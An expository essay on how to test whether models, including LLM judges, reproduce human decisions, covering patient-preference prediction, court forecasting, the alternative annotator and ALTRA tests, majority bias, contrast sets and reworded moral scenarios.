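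*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on treatment choices that it hadn't seen. The 50 patients were synthetic, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. A good score would show that GPT-4 can recover the patterns in the generated data, but real patients' choices may be less regular.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Many ethicists object that a correct prediction isn't enough. Shalowitz and colleagues illustrate the idea with a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. A database shows that 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics. Suppose he would refuse too, because he watched his brother die slowly of the same disease. The database's prediction is correct, but it isn't based on his reason. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents this as a worry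 about autonomy, arguing that the patient's own values should guide the decision, not correlations with race, age or social class.

Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised model mainly because of this objection, and using a patient's own writing answers part of it. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox replied that such a model still wouldn't understand the patient's reasoning. Earp and colleagues doubt that every preference comes from reasoning, and argue that whether a model can understand a person's reasons depends on what one means by "understand". A relative who projects her own wishes isn't following the patient's reasons either. The best answer may be to let people state in advance whether they would rather have a relative or a statistical prediction decide for them, as Shalowitz and colleagues suggested. If the man had chosen the database, using it would respect his wishes, even though it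 has no record of his brother.

A tester can check whose wishes a method gets wrong, though this doesn't settle the moral question. A rule that predicts refusal for everyone in a hopeless coma would be right about the 75% in the survey who would refuse, and wrong about everyone who would want to be kept alive. Another method could also score 75% but make mistakes in both groups. The tester should report accuracy separately for people who disagree with most others like them. The same check is useful for a panel member who often dissents.

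### Forecasting the US Supreme Court

In the medical studies, researchers can collect both sets of answers on the same day. Court decisions allow a harder test, in which forecasters must make their predictions before the judges decide. Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, found it surprising that legal scholars and political scientists had mostly explained decisions after the fact, since political scientists routinely forecast elections.

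*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) collected predictions from legal specialists and a statistical model before oral argument in every case the US Supreme Court heard in its 2002 term. The model used *classification trees*, which reach a prediction through a series of simple questions about a case. *Immigration Document Classification and Automated Response Generation* (2020) lists the model's six inputs: the lower court's circuit, the area of law, the type of petitioner, the type of respondent, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal, and whether the petitioner argued that a practice was unconstitutional. The model did not use the legal arguments themselves. It predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 59% for the specialists.

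Ruger and colleagues found that the specialists did best on the most ideologically extreme justices and had trouble with those in the centre. This matters a great deal when predicting the majority's decision. If the other eight justices split evenly, a forecaster who misses only the centre justice's vote gets the outcome wrong despite predicting 89% of the votes correctly. The specialists also did comparatively better on cases about judicial power, while the model did particularly well on economic cases.

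The contest covered only one term of about 70 cases, so the margin of error on a score of 75% is about 10 points. The nine justices had also served together since 1994, so the model had years of votes from the same people. The Court usually reverses most of the decisions it reviews, so always predicting "reverse" would be a strong baseline.

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, tested a model on a much longer record of 28,000 case outcomes and more than 240,000 votes by justices from 1816 to 2015. The model is a *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many classification trees. It evolves over time and predicts each decision using only information available beforehand. Over the past century, it beat a simple baseline by nearly 5%, even though the researchers had tuned the baseline with hindsight. The gain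 is modest, but it held up through changes of justices and of law that a study of a single term can't cover.

### Why testing forward in time is harder

Suppose a court overturns a precedent in 2010. If a tester splits the cases from 2000 to 2020 at random, the training set will include many rulings from after the change, and the model can learn the new rule from them, which a forecaster in 2009 couldn't have done. A random split also lets a model use a judge's later votes to predict her earlier ones.

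In *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2020), Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling predicted whether the court would find a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Their average accuracy was 75% when they didn't separate the cases by date, but 58–68% when they trained their models on earlier cases and predicted later ones. Some of that drop may come from other differences between the tests, such as the amount of training data.

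Even the lower scores may be too high, because the models read accounts of the facts that the court publishes together with its ruling. In an influential 2016 paper, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues used the text of published judgments, including these accounts, as a stand-in for the applications that people had sent to the court. But judges may describe a prisoner's injuries at length if they have decided that the police mistreated him, or dwell on missing medical records if they have rejected his claim. A model could then predict the ruling from how the court presents the facts. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, but researchers had few other texts to work with.

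The dispute is partly about what such a model is for. A model that reads finished judgments may be useful for sorting an archive, but someone deciding whether to apply to the court has no judgment to give it. Later researchers have tried to forecast rulings on pending applications from text that exists before the judgment. The same problem arises if a moderation panel's staff write up each post after the vote, so the tester should give the method the post as the panel first saw it.

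A test that predicts each case using only earlier data can still benefit from hindsight. Katz and colleagues already knew how two centuries of cases had ended when they designed their model, and could have noticed which design choices worked. Ruger and colleagues collected their predictions before anyone knew the outcomes. This procedure is better, but it requires waiting for the decisions, and a single term yields few of them.

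### What the records leave out

Most legal disputes never reach a ruling. People who are almost sure to lose often settle or give up, so the cases that judges decide tend to be closer than the rest. Suppose that out of 1,000 disputes, 800 are clear and 200 are close, and that 5% of the clear ones and half of the close ones go to court. The court then decides 40 clear cases and 100 close ones. A method that is right on 95% of clear cases and 60% of close ones would score 70% on those 140 cases, but 88% if judges had decided all 1,000 disputes.

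The selection of cases can also make a method look better than it is, as the easier medical scenarios probably did for the surrogates. The US Supreme Court chooses which cases to hear, and a record of its rulings doesn't include those choices, which are also a kind of judgment. A model trained on the rulings may therefore do badly on the thousands of cases the Court declined. Adding more decided cases wouldn't fix this, because they would have gone through the same selection.

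*Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes a plan by a researcher named Ahmad to test models that predict patients' treatment choices, using data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. He can confirm a prediction only if the patient survives and later says whether it was right. If a model predicts that a patient would refuse treatment and her doctors follow it, she will probably die and no one will be able to check the prediction. Survivors are also an unusual group, and Earp and colleagues point out that what they say after recovering may differ from what they would have said before. Ahmad hopes for about two-thirds accuracy, close to what relatives already achieve.

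Court records also lack second verdicts by the same judge on the same case. Appeals go to different judges, who often consider a different question. Supreme Court votes show how often justices disagree with one another, but not how often a justice would decide the same case differently the second time. Without a measure of self-agreement, nobody can say whether a score of 75% is close to the agreement ceiling or far below it. Surveys about hypothetical treatment choices can repeat questions, but the respondents aren't facing the decision. A moderation panel can get both real decisions and repeats by voting again on a random sample of posts it has already judged.

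## Does the extension agree with the judges as well as another judge does?

When a member leaves a moderation panel, the site looks for a replacement who will usually agree with the remaining members, without expecting perfect agreement. A tester can hold a model to the same standard by checking whether it agrees with the judges as well as another judge does. The tester then doesn't need to estimate the highest agreement possible, because the model and the human judge face the same disagreements among the other judges on the same cases. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical procedure, the *alternative annotator test* ("annotator" is the usual word in machine learning for someone who labels data). The test needs at least three judges, and 50 to 100 cases are usually enough.

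### One judge at a time

Suppose the panel has three members, Ada, Ben and Cleo. The tester first leaves out Ada and compares her verdicts and the model's with Ben's and Cleo's. Ada wins a post if her verdict matches more of theirs than the model's does, the model wins if its verdict matches more, and otherwise they tie. Ada's *lead* is the share of posts she wins minus the share the model wins.

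The model doesn't have to close this gap completely. Since a model is much cheaper than a person, the tester sets an allowance, $\varepsilon$, and checks whether Ada's lead is convincingly smaller than that. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.1 when the judges are crowd workers, 0.15 when they have had some training and 0.2 when they are experts. Score each of the $n$ posts as 1 if Ada wins, −1 if the model wins and 0 for a tie. If these scores have mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s$, the test statistic is

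$$t = \frac{\bar d - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

A strongly negative $t$ gives a small p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the model if Ada's true lead equalled the allowance.

The tester then does the same for Ben and Cleo. Three tests give the model three chances to get lucky, so the tester applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction. This sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th with

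$$\frac{i}{m}\cdot\frac{0.05}{1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m}$$

For three judges, the thresholds are 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the next and 0.027 for the largest. The tester finds the largest p-value below its threshold. The model beats the judge with that p-value and every judge with a smaller one. The model passes if it beats at least half of the judges.

Say the three members have voted to keep or remove 100 posts. They are unanimous on 70, and the others outvote Ada on 6, Ben on 10 and Cleo on 14. The model contradicts all three on 8 of the unanimous posts. It joins the majority against Ada on 4 posts, against Ben on 8 and against Cleo on 12. A judge wins only the posts on which the model contradicts everybody, and the model wins only the posts on which it helps to outvote that judge. With an allowance of 0.1, the results are:

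| Judge left out | Judge wins | Model wins | Ties | Judge's lead | p-value | Threshold | Does the model beat the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 8 | 4 | 88 | 4 points | 0.043 | 0.027 | No |
| Ben | 8 | 8 | 84 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.018 | Yes |
| Cleo | 8 | 12 | 80 | −4 points | 0.001 | 0.009 | Yes |

In this test, the model "beats" a judge if it is at worst slightly less typical of the panel than that judge is. The model beats two of the three judges, Ben and Cleo, so it passes. Without the allowance for being slightly less typical, it would beat none of them, because it is only level with Ben and its small advantage over Cleo could easily be luck.

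Calderon and colleagues also propose a score for comparing models, the *average advantage probability*. It is the share of cases on which the model does at least as well as the judge left out, averaged over the judges. Ties count in the model's favour, so a high score doesn't show that the model beats the judges. The model in the example scores 92%, but by the same measure the judges do at least as well as the model on 92% of cases too.

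### Results from early 2025

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets and six models: Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the results are better evidence about the test than about what models can do now. Two of the models couldn't process images, so the last two tasks used only the other four.

| What the judges decided | Judges | Models that passed |
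|---|---|---|
| How two associated words are related | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| Whether replies to queer teenagers gave good emotional support | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| Which of two chatbot conversations was better | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| How articles on climate change framed the subject | 4 trained judges | 5 of 6 |
| Whether restaurant reviews were positive about food, service and so on | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
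| How many stars a restaurant review gave | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| How good a summary was | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| How good a prompt was | 13 trained judges | 2 of 6 |
| What features a skin lesion had | 6 trained judges | 2 of 4 |
| What an abstract shape looked like | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |

Models passed in 25 of the 56 combinations. The results depended heavily on the task, even among questions in the same dataset. All six models did well at judging whether a reply to a teenager was sensitive, but they all failed on four of the other nine questions about the same replies.

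In these runs, the prompts included none of the judges' verdicts, so a pass didn't show that a model could extend them. When the researchers added four example verdicts to the prompt, nearly all the models they tried improved, and two then passed the test on summaries.

The allowance strongly affects which models pass. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models, the models passed on almost every dataset at allowances above 0.3 and failed on all but one below 0.05. Since the allowance reflects how much cheaper a model is, a pass is evidence that the model is good enough to justify the savings, not that it is faithful to the judges. The allowance also lets the model fall furthest short of the experts, which is odd if the aim is fidelity. A tester who cares about fidelity should publish each judge's lead with its margin of error, so that readers can apply their own allowance.

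When verdicts are lopsided, a model can also pass by giving the same verdict every time. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo all vote to remove the same 5 posts out of 100 and keep the rest. A model that keeps everything trails each judge by 5 points, which is within the allowance of 0.1 (10 points), so it beats all three. Calderon and colleagues found something similar in the summaries. For factual consistency, 89% of the majority ratings were a 5 out of 5, and Mistral, which also gave mostly fives, was the only model to pass. Its ratings of summaries overall correlated at just 0.12 with the experts'. The researchers suggest giving more weight to cases with a rare majority verdict, so that the five removals would count as much as the other 95 posts.

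### When different judges saw different cases

The alternative annotator test requires the tester to know who gave each verdict and to have about 30 verdicts from each judge. Crowd workers who rate only a few cases each, like those in *Case Repositories*, wouldn't qualify. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops both requirements. Its team includes all three people who created the first test.

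In their method, a program draws a random sample of the cases, with repeats allowed, and picks three human verdicts on each. It measures agreement among these verdicts by *Krippendorff's alpha*, a relative of kappa that works for any number of judges. Then it replaces one of the three verdicts on each case with the model's and measures agreement again. The program does this hundreds of times, and the model passes if agreement falls by less than an allowed amount in at least 95% of the runs.

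The allowance is a tenth of the human disagreement. If the human panels have an alpha of 0.4, their disagreement is 0.6, so the mixed panels' alpha may be 0.06 lower, at 0.34. The allowance for the model itself is larger, because only two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include it. The paper's formulas imply that a model that uses each answer as often as people do can disagree with a person up to 15% more often than two people disagree with each other. If two people differ on 20% of posts, the model may differ from a person on up to 23%.

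Omar and colleagues checked the method on simulated judges who try to report a true answer and sometimes err. The method should pass simulated models that err less often than the judges and fail those that err more often. With four possible answers and 200 cases, it passed 98% of the better models and about 1% of the worse ones. With 100 cases, it passed 88% of the better models. The results barely changed when each judge decided only one case, which is the situation the method is designed for. When the method and the alternative annotator test wrongly passed worse models at the same rate, the method passed more of the better ones.

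They conclude that about 100 cases often suffice. In their experiments with real data, models that passed with 300 cases typically needed 111 to pass. But that estimate is too optimistic for a moderation panel, because its votes have only two possible answers, keep or remove. In the simulations with two answers, only 82% of the better models passed with 200 cases.

The simulations also assume that a good model finds the true answer. If the judges share a bias, a model with the same bias will agree with them, and Omar and colleagues call this a limitation of every test that relies on human verdicts. This isn't a limitation when testing fidelity, because a model that repeats the judges' shared mistakes gives the verdicts they would have given.

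On 20 real datasets, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when they reasoned step by step first. The total rises to 95, or 47%, if a model passes when any of up to five ways of prompting worked, though some of the extra passes may be luck because models had several attempts at the same cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. The task again mattered more than the model. On moral judgments about real-life anecdotes, replacing a person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.38 to 0.45. On judgments of how lonely the writer of a text was, people agreed with one another at 0.90, and replacing a person with the best model lowered agreement to 0.61.

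If the judges hardly agree with each other, passing the test means little. A simulated model that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but passed in 62–92% of runs when agreement was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2.

### Passing by siding with the majority

A model can pass either test without ever voicing a minority view. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the majority verdict gets the highest possible average advantage probability, 1. When the judge left out belongs to the majority, she and the model tie. When she dissents, more of the other judges share the majority's verdict than share hers, so the model wins. (This is also how a model can agree with judges better than they agree with one another.)

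In the example, all 14 of Cleo's dissents would count as wins for such a model. She may vote to remove those posts because she is the only member who recognises insults aimed at her community, in which case the model would gain from missing every one of those insults. Calderon and colleagues raise the same concern about hate speech, where the one judge who spots the offence often comes from an underrepresented group.

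With three judges and two possible verdicts, the score can't distinguish a model that follows the majority from a perfect copy of Cleo. When the tester leaves out Ada or Ben, Cleo is one of the two remaining judges, so the copy always matches at least one of them. The copy never loses a post, so it also scores 1.

In bigger panels, a model that follows the minority's standard is likely to fail. Omar and colleagues simulated ten judges in two groups with different standards, and models that followed one group or the other. Models that followed the larger group usually passed, sometimes even when they made more errors than the judges. When one group was much larger than the other, models that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if they made fewer errors than the judges in that group.

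One remedy is to run the test separately within each group. Omar and colleagues did this with 123 people who had rated the safety of chatbot conversations, divided into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the researchers drew panels from all the raters, but only one of them, Gemma 3 12B, also passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and one of those failed in two more groups. Omar and colleagues see this as a misalignment that the pooled test had averaged out. The evidence is thin because every failure was narrow. If a good model had a 95% chance of passing in each group and the results were independent, it would fail in at least one of 13 groups about half the time. The Latinx raters also agreed with one another more than any other group did, which set a higher standard for the models.

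In 49 of the 71 passes, the model raised the panel's agreement. Omar and colleagues read this as a sign that the model is better than another person from the same pool, but it is a warning if the aim is to preserve the judges' range of opinion. A stricter version of their test would fail a model that makes the panel *more* consistent than people are. That version needs far more data. Simulated models exactly as reliable as the judges passed it only 36% of the time with 200 cases and 52% with 300.

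Calderon and colleagues instead suggest giving extra weight to some judges, such as those from minority groups, or to cases that a single judge has flagged. This can work, but the site then has to decide openly whose verdicts count for more.

### Predicting how the judges split

A model can represent dissent by predicting what share of the judges would give each verdict. The tester has to check these predictions case by case, because a model can get the average level of dissent right while being wrong about every case. Suppose the judges are unanimous about one post and evenly split over another. A model that predicts a three-to-one split on both would have the right average but be wrong about both posts.

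Recent work suggests that language models predict the most common answer better than they predict how people's answers divide. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), whose title states its main finding, treats both human and model answers as distributions and proposes ways to bring them closer. It cites a 2026 study by Ni and colleagues, who found that language models generally predict human disagreement poorly across several tasks.

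*From Repetition to Recognition* (2026), a study of disinformation, found a similar gap despite respectable agreement scores. On one yes-or-no label, the models' majority verdict agreed with the human judges' at a kappa of 0.53–0.64, while the human judges agreed with each other at 0.50–0.58. Yet one model, Gemma, answered yes more often than either human judge in every comparison, by 4 to 28 points. The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people, even though each ran under four personas. The researchers suggest that people recognise different narratives because they have come across different things before, and the models in the experiment had no individual histories of this kind.

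The two kappas are also not directly comparable, because majority verdicts are less erratic than individual ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured this effect by keeping the models' answers fixed and changing only what they were compared with. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 higher on average against the majority of three people than against the people individually. This effect alone could account for much of the models' apparent advantage in the disinformation study.

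Other results are more encouraging. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asked models and three human judges questions about court opinions, and allowed "hard to say" as an answer. The models were less certain on questions where the people agreed less. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) used two models to grade answers to riddles. People disagreed on 27% of the answers where the models disagreed, and on about 3% where the models agreed. A site could use disagreement between models to choose which posts to send to its panel. But it shouldn't treat agreement between models as proof that the panel would agree, because the two models shared about two-thirds of their errors.

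Testing a prediction of how judges will split on a post takes many judges. If half of a large pool would remove a post, the share among five randomly chosen judges has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and among 100 judges it is still 5 points. A five-member panel therefore can't check predictions of how a wider public would split on individual posts, but it can check whether the posts predicted to be divisive divide the panel.

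### A random judge, the best judge or the panel

Both tests compare the model with a typical judge. This is the right comparison when the model will be one of several judges, or when a site would otherwise hire another judge of the same kind.

If one judge's word is final, the tester should compare the model's verdicts with hers. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test for this case, in which the model competes with less expert people to match a single expert. If the question is whether the model could replace the panel's best member, beating half of the judges isn't enough. The model in the example passed without beating Ada, who agreed with her colleagues most. The tester should also identify the best member on a separate set of posts, because the judge who scores highest on the test posts probably did so partly by luck.

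A model that will decide 10,000 posts alone replaces the whole panel, so the fair comparison is with a second panel. Suppose 80% of a large pool of judges would remove each post. One more judge from the pool would match the majority of a five-member panel 77% of the time, while the majority of a second five-member panel would match it 89% of the time. A model that matched the first panel's majority 80% of the time would therefore do better than an extra judge, but it would match that majority less often than a new panel would.

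## Paired cases that differ in one feature

A model can agree with a panel as well as another judge would and still miss a fact that decides some of the panel's cases. For example, the panel might remove a crude insult aimed at a stranger but keep the same words when the writer is teasing a friend. If few posts depend on this difference, a model that ignores it loses few points. In a *paired test*, the tester writes two versions of a case that differ in one feature, such as who the target is, and has the judges and the model each decide both. Each pair shows whether the feature changed the judges' verdict and whether it changed the model's.

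The tester needs some edits that probably matter to the panel and some that probably don't, such as changing the weather on the day of a quarrel. If every edit mattered, a model that changed its verdict after each one would look perfect. The tester uses these guesses only to choose the edits, and the panel's verdicts determine whether a feature mattered.

A panel member who sees both versions side by side will notice what the tester changed, and may adjust her verdicts to fit. Showing her the versions weeks apart, mixed in with other posts, is safer. With a large pool of judges, the tester can instead give each version to a different random group. This avoids the problem but can't show how many people would change their verdict. If 60% of each group would remove the post, it might be that nobody cares about the feature, or that 20% of people would remove only the first version and another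 20% only the second.

### Why ordinary accuracy misses the failure

Suppose the tester writes 1,000 pairs in which an insult's target is a stranger in one version and a friend in the other, and this changes the panel's verdict in 5% of them. A model that ignores this difference gives both versions the same verdict. If it makes no other mistakes, it is right about both versions in 950 pairs and about one version in the other 50. That is 1,950 correct verdicts out of 2,000, or 97.5%, even though the model never gets both versions right when the target matters.

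Sorting the pairs shows the problem. In the made-up results below, the panel and a model each decided 100 pairs, and the edits matter more often.

| | Model's verdict changed | Model's verdict stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's verdict changed | 22 | 18 |
| Panel's verdict stayed the same | 9 | 51 |

The model followed 22 of the panel's 40 changes (55%). It also changed its verdict in 9 of the 60 pairs where the panel's verdict stayed the same (15%). The tester should report both rates, because a model that changed its verdict in a random 55% of pairs would also follow about 55% of the panel's changes. Even with these errors, the model's accuracy on the 200 individual cases could be as high as 86.5%.

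The test should also check the direction of each change. If the panel goes from "remove" to "keep" while the model goes from "keep" to "remove", both change their verdicts, but the model gets both cases wrong.

### Edited test sets

Linguists have long used *minimal pairs*, pairs of words that differ in meaning and by a single sound. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues applied the idea to tests of language models in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). They worried that test cases often share the quirks of the training data, so a model can score well by learning those quirks. In one collection of sentence pairs, for example, the word "cat" almost never appears when the second sentence follows from the first.

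A *contrast set* is a small group of edited versions of one test case, each close to the original and usually with a different correct answer. A model gets credit for the set only if it answers every version correctly, including the original. Gardner and colleagues call the share of sets it gets right its *contrast consistency*. Researchers who knew the material well wrote the edits for ten datasets, usually taking one to three minutes per edit. They did not look at any model's answers, because edits written around one model's mistakes may not be a fair test of others.

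One model judged 93.8% of the original movie reviews correctly, 84.2% of the edited ones, and both versions in 77.8% of pairs. The edits were meant to turn a positive review negative or the reverse, so when the model got only one version right, it had given both the same verdict. This apparently explains nearly all the failures. The model's error rates on the two versions, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to almost exactly the 22.2% of pairs it failed, so it was wrong about both versions in hardly any pairs.

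A model can also score low on whole sets even when it responds to the edits. On a task about pairs of photographs, the model was right about 76.4% of the originals and 61.1% of the edited cases, but got only 30.1% of the sets entirely right. Each set had about three versions. If the model's errors had been independent, it would have got about 27% of the sets right, so the low score mostly reflects the number of cases it had to get right in each set. A tester who scores pairs as a whole should also compare the result with the score expected from independent errors. A method that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets both versions right in 64% of pairs.

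Gardner and colleagues tried four of the tasks themselves and did nearly as well on the edited cases as on the originals, with drops of 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the edits hadn't simply made the tasks harder. They also warn that contrast sets can reveal failures but not confirm success, since nobody can write every edit that would matter.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers revise movie reviews so that the opposite label applied, the text stayed coherent and nothing changed unnecessarily. An early neural network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of the originals but only 55.7% of the revised reviews. When trained on the revised reviews instead, it correctly classified 89.1% of those but only 62.5% of the originals. It had apparently learned clues, such as a film's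 genre, that happened to go with a verdict in the set it was trained on. Training on both sets brought its accuracy to 81.7% on the originals and 92.0% on the revised reviews.

Two workers revised each review, and the places they edited overlapped by only about a quarter. So there are many ways to reverse a verdict, and a single pair tests only one of them.

In these projects, the people who wrote or checked the edits decided the correct answers. That works for movie reviews, where almost anyone can tell praise from scorn. In a fidelity test, the panel has to judge the edited posts too, because the model should match how the panel responds to the edit.

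Pairs are also useful for testing methods that look up precedents. The tester can put one version among the precedents, with the panel's verdict, and hold out the other. A search for similar text will find the first version, and a method that ignores the differing feature will copy its verdict even when the panel gave the held-out version the opposite one. The tester should report this score separately, since ordinary posts rarely have such a close match with the opposite verdict.

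### Thirty reworded moral scenarios

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* applies a paired test to moral judgment. It re-examines a comparison by Dillion and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of moral scenarios and people's. The correlation held across ages and genders, and people took it as a sign that models might replace human participants in some psychological studies. But the scenarios came from earlier studies, so the model may have learned from very similar text. For the re-examination, Sarah Schröder and colleagues changed a few words, sometimes only a single letter, in each of 30 scenarios, so that the meaning changed but the text stayed almost the same.

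The researchers recruited Americans online and analysed the answers of 374 people. Each person rated either the originals or the rewordings, from −4 for extremely unethical to 4 for extremely ethical. Four models rated both versions ten times, after seeing some example ratings. One of them, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychological experiments.

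| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

In one scenario, someone cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him". Changing "shame" to "shave" raised people's average rating from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's only from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved when the prisoners were rightfully convicted (−1.35). GPT-4o-mini rated both campaigns at about 3.8.

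The rewording moved people's average rating across the scale's midpoint in 8 of the 30 scenarios, though only barely in one of them. GPT-4o-mini's rating never crossed the midpoint, yet it was on the same side as people's average in about 86% of all the original and reworded scenarios. This is another example of how ordinary accuracy can hide this kind of failure.

People rated every original scenario as clearly good or clearly bad, with averages close to 3 or −3. A method that gave every good act a 3 and every bad act a −3 would have correlated with people's ratings at about 0.99. The high correlations on the original wording therefore show only that the models could tell good acts from bad ones.

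The gap on the rewordings is too large to be due to chance. About 187 people rated each version, so the margin of error on a change in their average rating is roughly 0.4 points, far less than the average change of 2.20. The models' answers varied little between runs.

A more serious objection is that some of the new scenarios are very odd. In one, a man who originally stopped his wife from leaving home now stops her "from leaving earth or interacting with aliens". In another, someone closes a lift door on "an elderly mosquito". People may not have known how to rate these, and their ratings became more spread out, with a typical standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 1.6 for the originals. Some people may also have misread the edits. Helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection", instead of across it, still got an average rating of 1.76.

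Many edits change several things at once. Changing a wife who can't leave home to one who can't leave earth turns a case of abuse into science fiction, so the pair doesn't isolate a single moral feature. The models clearly missed something, but it is hard to tell which features they missed. Some of the plainest edits produced the largest gaps between human and model ratings. When taking a shortcut during a marathon in order to win became running on the course in order to win, people rated the new version at 1.22 and GPT-4o-mini rated it at −3.90.

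With only 30 scenarios, the evidence against Llama and Centaur is weaker than the evidence against the two GPT models. The correlation between ratings of the two versions wasn't significantly higher for Llama and Centaur than for people, although a separate test found that rewording affected these models' ratings differently from people's. None of the four models is strong by current standards, and GPT-4o-mini was small and cheap even in 2024.

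### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a replication of this test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest follow-up is *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, which tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each dilemma is about whether to break a moral rule, and GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One variation adds that killing him could prevent further deaths and crimes, another adds the hostages' terrified screams, and a third replaces the hostages with the reader's family.

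Nearly all the models became more likely to favor breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The answers of 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas shifted in the same direction. But people's answers shifted most in response to a personal relationship (12.2 points) and least in response to better consequences (8.3 points), whereas most models' answers shifted most in response to better consequences. The models' sensitivity to the edits is an improvement on GPT-4o-mini, whose answers hardly changed in response to the reworded scenarios. But the edits here are also easier to notice, since the variations about consequences and suffering were typically at least ten words longer than the original dilemmas.

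The researchers then tested whether each model's verdict changed most in the dilemmas where people's did. Agreement on the original dilemmas predicted this poorly. OpenHermes, a small model from 2023, agreed with people on only 35% of the originals, but the changes in its verdicts had rank correlations with people's of 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for suffering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 50% of the originals, but its correlations were only 0.40 and 0.20. With 20 dilemmas, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.4, which is too large to show which model follows people better.

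Newer models may not do better at this just because they are more capable. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a large study which found that training a model to be a useful assistant makes it worse at imitating people, and that the effect has grown with each generation. This is a reason to run a paired test on every new model, although the study itself wasn't one.

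The kidnapping variations also show how hard it is to change only one feature. Preventing further crimes adds a new fact about the outcome as well as a new emphasis, and a family may be smaller than a group of hostages. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) edited more carefully in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. To find the internal parts of models that produce moral verdicts, they needed pairs of short phrases that differed only in a moral respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. The two phrases in each pair have the same length and differ by one to three tokens (words or pieces of words). Other pairs have the same form but differ in manners, prudence or another standard, which helps to separate a reaction to morality from a reaction to any kind of criticism.

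Five people who didn't know the purpose of each pair then said which version was better and by what standard. Before collecting any ratings, Liga and colleagues had decided to keep a pair only if at least four of the five gave the intended answers, with further limits on how moral the difference seemed. They kept 227 of the 242 pairs. A tester could have outsiders screen edits in the same way, so that the panel judges only the pairs that pass.

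### Changes that come from noise

Judges sometimes change their verdict when nothing in the case has changed. If a judge independently departs from her usual verdict 10% of the time, two verdicts on the same post will differ 18% of the time, as in the earlier example about patients' treatment choices. A tester who edited the post between the two verdicts might wrongly attribute those changes to the edit.

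The remedy is to include *control pairs*, in which the judge sees the same post twice with no edit. Let $c$ be the share of control pairs on which her verdict changes, $f$ the share of edited pairs on which it changes, and $\pi$ the share on which the edit changes her *usual* verdict. When it does, her two verdicts differ unless she departs from her usual verdict exactly once, so

$$f = \pi(1-c) + (1-\pi)c \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \pi = \frac{f-c}{1-2c}$$

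If her verdict changes on 30% of edited pairs and 18% of control pairs, the edit changes her usual verdict on (0.30 − 0.18) / (1 − 2 × 0.18), or about 19%, of the pairs. Subtracting the two rates would give only 12%. The formula assumes she is equally erratic on every post. In the kidney surveys, people were much less consistent on close calls, so the tester should use the same posts for the control pairs and the edited pairs.

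Noise causes the most trouble when the feature rarely changes the judge's verdict. If the edit changes this judge's usual verdict in only 5% of pairs, her actual verdict changes in 21.2% of them, compared with 18% of the control pairs. Even a method that correctly predicted her usual verdict on every post would predict only 19% of her changes, because nearly all the others are accidents. The tester would need about 1,200 pairs of each kind for the difference between 21.2% and 18% to be as large as its margin of error.

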